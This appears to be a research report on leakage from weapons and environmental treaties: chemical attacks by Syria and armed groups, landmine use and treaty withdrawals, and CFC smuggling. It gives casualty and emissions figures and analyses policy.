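In early November inspectors also identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that on 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile and showed delegates in The Hague a piece of it. The Arabic word for a missile also means a rocket, so it may have been one of the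 rockets from May. In September, 19 of the 26 problems with the original declaration were still unresolved.

Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that a change of government had brought these weapons into the open after a decade of red lines, sanctions and strikes had failed to do so. That is true of the hidden stock, but the threat of force in 2013 led to the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that could otherwise have become sarin and mustard gas, and the later sarin attacks were far smaller than Ghouta. Syria's new rulers also have an unusual incentive to cooperate, because they want sanctions relief and the weapons are evidence against their enemies. A government that had hidden its own weapons would have much less reason to help inspectors find them.

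### Other states since 1997

Outside Syria, the best-documented cases of states using chemical weapons are assassination attempts. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died within the hour. The United States and South Korea blamed North Korea, which has never joined the convention and denies involvement.

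In March 2018 attackers put a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died months later after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. In August 2020 another Novichok almost killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain accused Russian military intelligence of the Salisbury attack, and Western governments also blamed Russia for Navalny's poisoning. Russia denies both accusations.

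Novichoks were not on the convention's lists in 2018, though its general ban on poisons used as weapons already covered them. Members added them to the most restricted list in 2019. That made possession easier to police in principle, but an amount small enough to fit in a perfume bottle is very hard for inspectors to find.

The allegations in Ukraine involve far more attacks but much weaker chemicals, mainly tear gas, which the convention bans in warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping tear-gas grenades from drones in thousands of incidents since 2022, usually to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the line of fire. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

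OPCW laboratories have found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from Ukrainian front-line positions. The organisation has not said who used it, because Ukraine's requests for help didn't give it a mandate to assign blame. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine. The samples can't confirm Ukraine's total or show how much of the gas was Russian.

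## Why have chemical attacks by armed groups stayed rare and small?

Armed groups have used chemical weapons for more than thirty years, but seldom and usually with few deaths. Of the 156,772 terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2015 in the Global Terrorism Database, 292 (0.19 per cent) involved chemicals. The usual explanation is that the weapons are hard to make, which is true of nerve agents, but there are other reasons. Ordinary bombs are easier to use and at least as deadly. Islamic State, which ran the largest chemical programme of any armed group since the convention took effect, also lost the city where it made its chemical weapons.

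### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, is the best test of the skill explanation because it had money, trained scientists and years to work. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the sect sprayed large amounts of botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and American bases. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood, which killed some pets and birds but hurt no people.

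Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that if a group with Aum's resources and motivation failed, biological weapons must be far harder to make than many people claim. One group's failure can't show whether another would fail, but he found no other attempt on that scale.

The sect did better with chemistry, making the nerve agents sarin and VX. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Its attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. These were the first lethal nerve-agent attacks by anyone other than a state, according to Wikipedia's *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*. Because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, the attacks are a baseline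 for later ones and don't count as leakage.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former leaders of the sect about how it developed its weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the project, thought the sect's chemical and biological programmes had needed different skills. He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel. Aum's leading chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, which is not a rare qualification.

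### Chlorine bombs in Iraq

Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the forerunner of Islamic State, used chlorine, which it didn't have to make. Between October 2006 and June 2007 it added chlorine to about 20 vehicle bombs, according to Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*. The targets included homes and markets. One attack in March 2007 exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas.

Strack (2017) reports in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* that the chlorine did not make the bombs any deadlier. It did frighten people, and it led American forces to hunt down anyone they believed was involved.

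The campaign ended within a few months of that attack. Strack connects the end to the arrest of a key leader. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley suggest that the group may have run out of chlorine, because the Iraqi government appears to have suspended shipments, or that it had less freedom to operate once more American troops arrived and Sunni tribes turned against it. These events happened too close together to separate their effects. If the government did cut off the chlorine, it caused serious harm, because water treatment plants needed it too. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley cite a cholera epidemic that infected 7,000 people as a sign of the shortage.

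### Islamic State's programme

When Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, it took over the university's laboratories, equipment and chemicals. UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq, found that Islamic State scientists had worked on at least eight toxic substances, turned two into weapons and tested some of the others on prisoners (*ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*).

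At first Islamic State mostly used chlorine. From the summer of 2015 it also fired sulfur mustard, a First World War agent that blisters the skin and lungs. Samples from the Syrian town of Marea showed that the mustard was made by a different process from the one Saddam Hussein's factories had used, so it had not come from his old stocks. Aum was the only non-state group that had previously made a chemical warfare agent in useful quantities.

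OPCW (2024) investigated a second attack on Marea, on 1 September 2015, and named at least 11 people with symptoms of mustard exposure. The shells came from Islamic State territory, and investigators concluded that nobody else had the means and motive. The joint UN and OPCW investigation also blamed the group for a mustard attack on the town of Umm Hawsh in September 2016, as SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017) records.

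Islamic State's worst known chemical attack was on Taza Khurmatu, a small Iraqi town south of Kirkuk, on 8 March 2016. Two children died and thousands of residents sought treatment. By December 2021, UNITAD, the UN team investigating the group's crimes, had identified more than 3,000 victims of its chemical attacks, according to the American Society of International Law.

Counts of the attacks differ widely between sources. IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) has by far the highest figure, drawn from local news and social media. Strack, who ran the project, warns that many of the reports had not been independently checked.

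| Count | Country | Attacks by Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Official investigations (OPCW and UN) | Syria | 3 |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights | Syria | 5 |
| Schneider and Lütkefend | Syria | About 7 |
| IHS Markit | Syria | 28 |
| UNITAD | Iraq | 1 confirmed, at least 12 possible |
| IHS Markit | Iraq | 48 |
| Binder, Quigley and Tinsley | Both | Possibly 37 |

Even the highest total, 76 attacks in about three years, is small beside the roughly 330 that Schneider and Lütkefend attribute to Syria's government.

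### Deaths per attack

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, summarises a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological and radiological attacks by non-state groups. The database covers 284 attacks and attempts from 1990 to 2024, about eight a year, and 83.5 per cent of them involved chemicals. In total, the 284 incidents killed at least 546 people, an average of 1.9 per attack or attempt.

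Most of the attacks killed nobody. Binder reports 65 fatal attacks but also says they made up 31.3 per cent of the total, which would be 89 attacks. The average fatal attack killed six to eight people, depending on which figure is right.

The averages for conventional bombs in *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* also exclude attacks that killed no civilians. When the attackers were unidentified, roadside bombs killed an average of two civilians, car bombs without a suicide driver killed seven, and suicide bombers killed 19. By these averages, a fatal chemical attack was about as deadly as a car bomb without a suicide driver.

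But the best-known chemical weapons contributed little to that average. The deaths in Matsumoto and Tokyo and the documented deaths from mustard add up to 24 of the 546. The rest came from less familiar attacks, many of them probably ordinary poisonings. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley found good evidence for only one death from Islamic State's mustard, that of a child in Marea. Two children also died in Taza Khurmatu, which makes three deaths in the 17 mustard attacks on IHS Markit's list.

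The Tokyo subway attack is the most notorious chemical attack by a non-state group, but it killed fewer people than the average suicide bombing by an unidentified attacker in Iraq. It was still deadlier than most attacks on underground trains. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* found that only 20 of 99 subway bombings with known casualties had killed anyone. Chemical attacks stand out much more for the number of people they injure and frighten than for the number they kill.

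The injury totals are unreliable. Binder's database has at least 5,845 injured in 35 years, but the attacks in Tokyo and Taza Khurmatu alone should account for more than 8,000. Either the database is missing most of the victims of one attack, or its compilers used a stricter definition of an injury. They work only from public sources, couldn't establish how many people were hurt in 38 attacks, and can't count plots that nobody discovered. Some governments also publish very little. All but two of the Chinese events in the database come from 1998, when Beijing reported 22 events by one group.

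The Global Terrorism Database has similar problems. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) puts the Tokyo toll at seven dead and 500 injured, so its casualty totals are best ignored. Its count of incidents is more useful, and shows a peak of 32 in 2016 and a fall to between three and five a year by 2020–2021. Binder also finds a decline, and every attack in the Maryland database since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

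### How much does skill explain?

Binder says most of the people who try these weapons know little chemistry or biology. Islamic State had more expertise than most, but no one has shown that it ever produced a nerve agent. Some of its staff had reportedly worked for Saddam Hussein's chemical programme, though Strack thinks they were probably junior. He also points out that making low-grade mustard doesn't take great expertise and that the knowledge is widely available. Unlike other groups, Islamic State had captured a city, which gave it laboratories, chemicals and places to hide them.

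Killing people with poison takes much less skill than making a nerve agent. Binder's records include 12 lone criminals who together killed 203 people, at least five each. Only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education. Lack of skill therefore helps to explain why nerve-agent attacks are rare, but not why armed groups so seldom use simpler poisons.

AI developers now take precautions in case their models lower this barrier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies were mainly worried about biology.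 Models have improved a great deal since, so those assessments are a poor guide to current models. Judging by Aum and Islamic State, advice from a model would remove only part of the difficulty, because a group would still need equipment, materials and somewhere safe to work.

### Why bother with gas?

Armed groups already have conventional weapons that work. Binder counts 32 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons instead. Plotters can also switch from conventional weapons to chemicals. In Sydney in 2017, two brothers taking instructions from Islamic State gave up a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an airliner, and then returned to chemicals before police arrested them.

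Islamic State found an easier way to get much the same effect as gas on the battlefield. By early 2017 it was regularly dropping small bombs from shop-bought drones, which forced advancing troops to stop and take cover. Strack notes that drones didn't need specialist crews, who were scarce and whom American aircraft were targeting.

Military pressure did the most to end the programme. In February 2016 American special forces captured one of its leading figures, and what he told them led to air strikes on laboratories and staff. Attacks still rose at first, and IHS Markit's count peaked at eight that April. Iraqi forces then cut Mosul off, and after January 2017 nearly all the recorded attacks were in the city. Strack found none between the group's loss of Mosul that summer and October, even though it was fighting for survival elsewhere. Evidently it hadn't managed to replace what it had lost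 in Mosul.

Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State account for most of the peaks in Binder's data. A low average over 35 years therefore depends on how rarely such groups appear and how quickly someone breaks them up.

### What the convention can take credit for

The convention helped most clearly by reducing the chemical stocks that armed groups could capture. Syria's last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, the month Islamic State proclaimed its caliphate and began overrunning military bases. Strack found no sign that the group obtained more than basic ingredients from Iraqi or Syrian government stocks.

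In Iraq, most of the credit belongs to UN inspectors, who had dismantled Saddam Hussein's chemical plants in the 1990s under a separate mandate. When Islamic State seized his main plant at Muthanna in July 2014, it found two sealed bunkers of damaged rockets and contaminated waste. The Iraqi government later said the group had not opened them. Leftover weapons elsewhere in the country were a danger, and American intelligence reportedly bought 400 old chemical munitions on the black market there in 2005 and 2006.

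Controls on raw materials did much less to limit attacks. The convention's trade rules don't cover chlorine, and Islamic State got its supplies from factories inside its own territory anyway. Insiders can also get around domestic controls. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii whose businesses included a termite-control company released a fumigant in nightclubs five times.

It is harder to say how much stigma matters, or how much of it comes from the convention. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley searched more than 80 issues of Islamic State's magazines and newspaper, and found no mention of chemical weapons in the issues that followed 16 of its attacks. The group boasted about almost everything else it did. It may have kept quiet for fear of disgusting its own supporters, or because the results disappointed it. The researchers suspected that the leadership had never fully backed the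 programme, but UNITAD later found that the highest leaders had authorised the attacks and paid rewards to the units that carried them out, so any embarrassment they felt did not prevent the attacks.

Other rebel groups may have been more easily deterred, since very few have attempted chemical attacks. Fear of prosecution under the convention probably isn't the reason. Christian Ritscher, then head of UNITAD, knew of hardly any case in which a court had tried a non-state group for using chemical weapons, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Japanese courts did convict Aum's leaders, but on murder charges.

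## Who still lays landmines, and where do armed groups get them?

Russia and Myanmar lay the most antipersonnel mines, and neither has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Ukraine, which did join, also lays them, as do armed groups in about a dozen countries. Most of these groups build their own mines, so closing mine factories has done little to stop them. Armed groups in Myanmar also capture factory-made mines from the army.

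### What the treaty changed

By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stockpiles, according to Landmine Monitor. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks to destroy, though their deadlines had passed in 2008 and 2010 respectively. Ukraine last reported close to 3.4 million mines, about as many as it had destroyed since 1999.

Most countries that made antipersonnel mines have stopped. Of the 12 that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines still lists as producers, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing them now. The other eight stay on the list because they haven't ruled out making them again. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States gave up production without joining the treaty.

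Open trade between governments has almost ended as well. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, but in late 2024 it announced two transfers to Ukraine. It didn't disclose how many mines it sent. Iran has recently advertised mines for export.

The number of people killed or injured each year fell for more than a decade and then rose. Earlier editions of Landmine Monitor recorded about 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The total passed 8,000 in 2016, during wars in Afghanistan, Libya, Ukraine and Yemen. It dropped below 5,000 in 2022 and has risen every year since.

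The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* came out on 24 November and records at least 6,929 casualties in 2025. MAG, a charity that clears mines, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that this is 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of these people died and 4,930 survived with injuries, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The fate of the other 44 is unclear.

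### What the casualty figures measure

These totals don't measure new use, because they include people hurt by mines from wars that ended decades ago, by mines meant for vehicles, and by shells, grenades and cluster bomblets that failed to explode when fired. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, home-made mines caused 2,077 and factory-made antipersonnel mines 1,540, together 58 per cent. Other explosives and unidentified devices caused the rest.

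Casualties in Syria rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025, an increase equal to about 90 per cent of the worldwide rise. This was mainly because civilians went home after Assad fell and came across explosives left over from the war. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the 2026 edition, called Syria "a post-war crisis" in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 casualty total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use contributed to the total, above all in Myanmar, but it doesn't explain the increase, because Myanmar's casualties fell slightly, from 2,029 to 1,891.

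A country can also have many new mines but few recorded casualties. Landmine Monitor recorded only 293 casualties in Ukraine in 2024, although the campaign describes the mining there as the most widespread in decades. Many civilians have left front-line areas, and neither army publishes its losses to mines.

Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a somewhat better indicator. They tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest number since 2011. Much of that increase probably happened in Myanmar, where casualties of all kinds rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and then doubled again in 2024. Antipersonnel mines caused two-thirds of the 2024 casualties there, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. That is about 1,350 people, so if factories made most of those mines, Myanmar had the bulk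 of the world total.

### States that never joined

Russian forces have used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. Factory markings show that some were made in Soviet times and others as recently as 2021. Ukraine never owned several of these types, which helps deminers work out who laid them. Russian troops lay mines by hand, by rocket and increasingly by drone. Human Rights Watch verified footage from Russian military channels of drones dropping small mines on residential streets in Kherson.

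Myanmar's army has laid mines in every year that Landmine Monitor has covered, and has laid more since it seized power in February 2021. It puts them around bases, phone towers and pipelines. A defence ministry official told the campaign's researchers in 2019 that troops in border areas do this when they are few in number. Soldiers have also forced civilians to walk ahead of them through mined areas, and five people reportedly died that way in September 2025. Myanmar has voted since 2022 for the annual UN resolution promoting the treaty, but its ambassador in those years opposed the junta, so the votes don't show what the army intends.

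The evidence against Iran is weaker. Local human rights groups accuse its Revolutionary Guards of laying mines on smuggling routes near Afghanistan and Pakistan. Nobody knows exactly when the mines were laid, but the victims were often farmers and fuel carriers on ground they used regularly, which suggests that the mines were recent.

South Korea's military has watched North Korean soldiers lay mines on roads and hillsides in the border zone since December 2023, and has seen several of them injured by their own mines. North Korea has also mined its border with China, reportedly to stop people from defecting or smuggling.

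### Members accused of breaking the treaty

The first well-documented case against Ukraine comes from Izium, a city Russia occupied for much of 2022. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people there and concluded that rockets had scattered antipersonnel mines near Russian military positions, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. A United Nations commission also found that Ukrainian forces had probably used such rockets. Ukraine opened an investigation in 2023 but gave the treaty's members no update after June 2024. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the inquiry was still open.

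The evidence of later use comes largely from Ukrainians. Soldiers have posted videos of drones dropping mines on Russian trenches, and others have shown artillery shells carrying mines that the United States supplied. Volunteers raised money online to make 10,000 mines for drones to drop. The campaign couldn't verify where the filmed mines landed. Some of the footage comes from Russian soldiers, who have an obvious motive to invent a Ukrainian violation, but Ukrainian units had little reason to invent one by their own side. Ukraine therefore very likely uses antipersonnel mines, though nobody outside its army knows how many.

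In its April 2025 report under the treaty, Ukraine declared that it does not produce antipersonnel mines. That may be accurate for state factories, but it is hard to reconcile with the volunteers' appeals or with a newspaper feature that month about a military unit making mines for drones.

The case against Cambodia is more contested. On 16 July 2025, three Thai soldiers on a routine patrol near the Cambodian border stepped on a mine. A week later, another soldier lost a leg in a second explosion, and four days of fighting followed. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines of a type that Thailand has never stocked. After the ceasefire, Thai troops found 18 mines at a position that Cambodian soldiers had held, two in the ground and 16 in a sack.

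Cambodia denies laying any. It argues that the mines were old, that they lay on its own side of the border, and that no independent body has investigated. A British-based mine expert who studied photographs from the Thai military and Reuters judged that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. He didn't think floods could have cleaned old mines and then buried them neatly again.

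Thailand formally requested clarification under the treaty on 24 July, and Cambodia replied in October. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found evidence of new use on the border but attributed it to "unconfirmed actors". The photographs are good evidence that somebody laid new mines but weaker evidence of who did. Thailand first made the accusation when the two countries were about to go to war.

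### How armed groups get their mines

The 2026 edition found new mine use by armed groups in Colombia, India, Pakistan and nine African countries in or near the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The ABC News story separately reports widespread mine use by militias in Myanmar, which brings the total to thirteen countries, the same ones as in the 2025 edition.

The African cases are the least certain. Reporting is sparse, researchers can rarely visit, and it is often unclear whether the victim set off the bomb or someone else detonated it remotely. Most reports blame jihadist groups, though some in Mali and the Central African Republic blame the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. In Pakistan, a local partner of the campaign counted 43 landmine incidents in 2024, up from five in 2022, but news reports consistently did not identify who had laid the mines.

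Armed groups make mines from common materials, capture them from armies, or dig up mines others have laid. Colombian groups rely on making their own, while groups in Myanmar use all three methods.

Colombia's government once made antipersonnel mines, but it joined the treaty, stopped production and finished destroying its stockpile in 2004. Rebels there have had no large government stock to capture since then, and they make their own mines. The government's database lists 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, 13 per cent more than in 2023. It attributes 708 of them to dissidents from the FARC, a guerrilla army that made peace in 2016, and 164 to the ELN, another guerrilla group.

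Another 788 incidents occurred in the first seven months of 2025, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 1,350. The government is fighting these groups and so has reason to blame them, but it left 77 of the 2024 incidents unattributed for lack of evidence.

In Myanmar, armed groups take mines from the army. The campaign reviewed photographs of army-made mines that armed groups had captured in every month from January 2022 to August 2025, in almost every part of the country. Earlier editions of Landmine Monitor also recorded groups digging up the army's mines to lay them elsewhere.

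Armed groups can also take over minefields that others have laid. In May 2024 the Arakan Army, an ethnic rebel force, captured Myanmar's border with Bangladesh and began charging people for safe passage through the mines. One woman said she and her brother had paid 10,000 kyats each, a little under five dollars.

Myanmar's rebels also make mines. The opposition government said in 2023 that it had over 300 local defence groups. It is often impossible to work out which group laid a particular mine. Media close to the army and media close to the rebels each report victims of the other side's mines, and they rarely report the same incidents.

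If Myanmar's army stopped making mines, its opponents would gradually run out of mines to capture. Colombia's experience suggests that they would then make more of their own. A home-made mine needs only ordinary materials, a small workshop and someone who knows how to build it. Governments have no plant to inspect or shipment to seize, and the materials, like chlorine, have too many lawful uses to ban. More than 50 members lack adequate laws to punish people who make or lay mines, and even good laws have little effect where the police can't go.

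Closing factories limits how many mines a group can lay. One type of Soviet rocket scatters 312 mines at once. The Colombian army destroyed 3,958 antipersonnel mines between January and mid-August 2024, about as many as 13 of these rockets carry. Ukrainian volunteers raised money for 10,000 mines, which would fill about 32 rockets.

Fewer mines don't necessarily mean fewer victims, however. Worldwide, home-made mines killed or injured more people in 2024 than factory-made antipersonnel mines. Armed groups often place home-made mines on the roads and paths that people use every day, whereas armies lay many of their mines around their own positions.

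### Promises from armed groups

Armed groups can't join the treaty, so a Swiss organisation called Geneva Call offers them a pledge to sign instead, the Deed of Commitment. Groups that sign promise never to use, make or transfer antipersonnel mines, including home-made ones. They also agree to help with clearance and to let Geneva Call check that they comply. Geneva Call can publicise violations but can't punish them.

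The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts 48 signatories. Including groups that made their own declarations or gave up mines in a peace agreement, at least 70 armed groups have pledged to stop using mines since 1997. No group made a new pledge between January 2024 and October 2025.

Some signatories have kept their promise. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. A rebel group's promise can also make it easier for a government to commit. Sudan ratified the treaty in 2003, two years after the main rebel army in the south had signed the deed, so its government did not have to give up mines alone.

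Other promises lapsed when fighting resumed. In 2015 eight armed groups in Myanmar, including the Karen National Union (KNU), signed a ceasefire that committed them to stop planting mines. In January 2025 the KNU's armed wing mined a road in Kayin state, killing a Buddhist monk and injuring another person. The group had warned villagers beforehand, so it evidently still cared somewhat about civilians but had decided that it needed the mines.

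Groups also split. The FARC gave up mines as part of its peace agreement, but dissidents who rejected or abandoned that agreement are now responsible for 70 per cent of Colombia's recorded incidents. Neither they nor the main jihadist groups in the Sahel have signed the deed. The groups most willing to sign are probably those that depend least on mines or most want international recognition, so signatories' good behaviour is only weak evidence that the deed caused it.

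### Leaving the treaty

Five members have left the treaty lawfully, the first to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Lebanon joined in May 2026, according to Landmine Monitor (2026), so membership fell by four, to 162.

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states explained their decision in a joint statement in March 2025. They wrote that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes.

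These arguments support keeping an option open, but they don't establish that the mines would be of much use, and some of the same countries' armed forces had recently doubted it. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed withdrawing from the treaty. He said that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, that more modern weapons could do the same job, and that somebody would have to watch a minefield day and night. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. Finland's forces wrote in 2022 that antipersonnel mines were not a critical capability. The Finnish government reviewed the question again in early 2025 but didn't publish the result.

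The war in Ukraine may have changed some minds. Ukrainian units now use drones to drop mines in front of small groups of Russian soldiers trying to slip through their lines, which is a different task from stopping armoured vehicles. The treaty's rules also gave these governments a reason to hurry. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but not while the country is in an armed conflict, so a government that waited until Russia attacked could not have lawfully withdrawn during the war.

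Campaigners answer that the military benefit is small and the harm to civilians lasts for decades. Common Dreams quoted Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, as saying that five states had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months", while clearing mined land can take decades and enormous resources. The head of the International Committee of the Red Cross rejected the idea that any antipersonnel mine is safe. More than 80,000 people signed a petition against the withdrawals.

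Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will start making antipersonnel mines, which Finland and Poland also made in the past. Estonia and Latvia plan to acquire new stocks. Poland has talked of acquiring a million landmines for its borders with Russia and Belarus. Deminers around the world destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that rate, destroying a million would take almost nine years. A disciplined army that kept accurate maps could remove its own mines much faster, but only if it still controlled the ground and nobody had moved the mines.

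Ukraine couldn't withdraw from the treaty because it was already at war, so on 18 July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. It invoked a general rule of treaty law that lets a state suspend some agreements after a fundamental change of circumstances. When Ukraine joined, it was relying on a 1994 memorandum in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, a promise Russia broke by invading.

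The campaign mainly objects that the treaty forbids antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no exceptions. A ban on a weapon of war is meant for wartime, so the treaty's members must have foreseen that one of them could be invaded. That argument is persuasive. The campaign also argues that the rule about changed circumstances doesn't apply during armed conflict, which is less clear, because the article it cites doesn't settle what happens to treaties when a war begins.

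Whatever the law, the announcement will probably change little for Ukraine's army, which appears to have already been using mines for years. The greater risk is that another member at war will follow Ukraine's example. The campaign described other governments' public reaction to these developments as "relatively muted", whereas at least 46 countries besides Ukraine have condemned or expressed concern about Russia's mines.

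## How large was the leakage, and what kept it small or let it grow?

Illegal CFCs amounted to a few per cent of what the world made or released before the Montreal Protocol, but often to between a tenth and a third of emissions or sales at the time of the violations. There is no comparable rate for chemical weapons or landmines, because nobody knows how many weapons Syria hid or how many mines armies and rebels have laid. Across the cases, how much the violators wanted what was banned explains more of the leakage than how closely anyone could monitor them.

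### CFC-11

The world emitted about 13 Gg a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, when emissions averaged 56 Gg a year. This was an increase of 23 per cent, with a one-standard-deviation range of 11 to 36 per cent. But the extra 13 Gg a year was only 3.7 per cent of peak emissions, which were about 350 Gg a year in 1987.

The 23 per cent figure measures how far the violation set back the phase-out while it lasted, and the 3.7 per cent figure measures how much of the original problem returned. The harm depends on how much gas escaped in total, so a better measure of it is the delay in the ozone layer's recovery, which is 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that the episode will thin the ozone layer by less than 0.1 per cent worldwide at its worst, and by less than 1 per cent over Antarctica in September.

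Another possible baseline is what old foam and equipment would have released if nobody had made new CFC-11. Emissions in 2019 were 52 Gg, about 15 per cent above this baseline if leaks from old products had kept falling along their 2002–2012 trend. The protocol's technical panel expected less than 20 Gg that year, and actual emissions were more than two and a half times that.

Much of this disagreement comes from assumptions about how long equipment lasts, which can make a leakage rate look trivial or alarming. Chipperfield and colleagues report that the panel's model produces figures close to the trend for 2012–2017 if it assumes a longer working life for large air-conditioning units.

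The whole episode released an extra 120 to 440 Gg of CFC-11. Companies that reported their output had made about 8,700 Gg by 2000, according to a table published by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention. The excess is 1.4 to 5 per cent of that total, and a smaller share of all the CFC-11 ever made, because some producers never reported.

### Smuggled CFC-12

US officials estimated that smugglers brought in 20 million pounds of CFCs, or about 9,100 tonnes, in 1996. That was 2.5 to 3 per cent of US production in 1986, the nearest available baseline for former US consumption. *Holes in the ozone treaty*, an article written shortly before the American ban, equates 53,500 tons with 15 per cent of 1986 production, which implies a total of about 357,000 tons. The percentage is a range because it depends on which kind of ton the article used. Production is a rough guide to consumption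 because it includes exports and leaves out imports.

The leakage rate is much higher when measured against remaining demand. *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney, 1999) summarises a study for the EPA that estimated American demand for CFC-12 at 27 million pounds in one year of the late 1990s. If smugglers did bring in 20 million pounds a year, they could have supplied 74 per cent of that demand.

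The same study suggests that they brought in much less. It estimated illegal imports at 15 to 30 million pounds for 1994 and 1995 together, and half as much for 1996 and 1997 together because of law enforcement. That is 3.75 to 7.5 million pounds a year in 1996–97, or 14 to 28 per cent of demand. Even the top of that range is well under half the official figure for 1996.

The low end of the range may be too low. According to the EPA, one convicted importer brought in over 8 million pounds. If nearly all of that arrived in 1994 and 1995, this importer alone accounted for about half of the low estimate.

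Campaigners had a much higher estimate. *CFCs Exported Legally, but Smuggled In* (1995), a New York Times story carried by the Roanoke Times, reported a private group's estimate that smugglers brought up to 22,000 tons a year into the United States, a third of the amount sold there. *Holes in the ozone treaty* attributes the same number to Ozone Action, a campaign group that had analysed trade documents. 22,000 tons is 6 per cent of production in 1986. Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* says smuggled CFCs made up as much as 30 per cent of a shrinking American market.

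American stock figures are too imprecise to show how much CFC-12 was smuggled into the country. Shapiro & Associates' *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (1998), a consultants' report for the Canadian government, describes the EPA's model of supply and demand. The model put the national stock of CFC-12 at about 50 million pounds at the start of 1997, but estimates for each part of the industry added up to anything from 31 to 69 million. With a range that wide, even 20 million pounds of smuggled gas could go undetected. The model's makers knew about illegal imports but left them out of the calculations.

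Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of CFCs a year worldwide. That is 2 to 4 per cent of world consumption in the late 1980s, which Welch puts at 1.1 million tonnes. EFCTC, the European industry group, describes 38,000 tonnes as 20 per cent of the legal trade in the mid-1990s. Smuggling as a percentage of legal trade rises as the phase-out shrinks that trade, even if smugglers sell no more than before, and the percentage cannot be calculated once legal trade ends.

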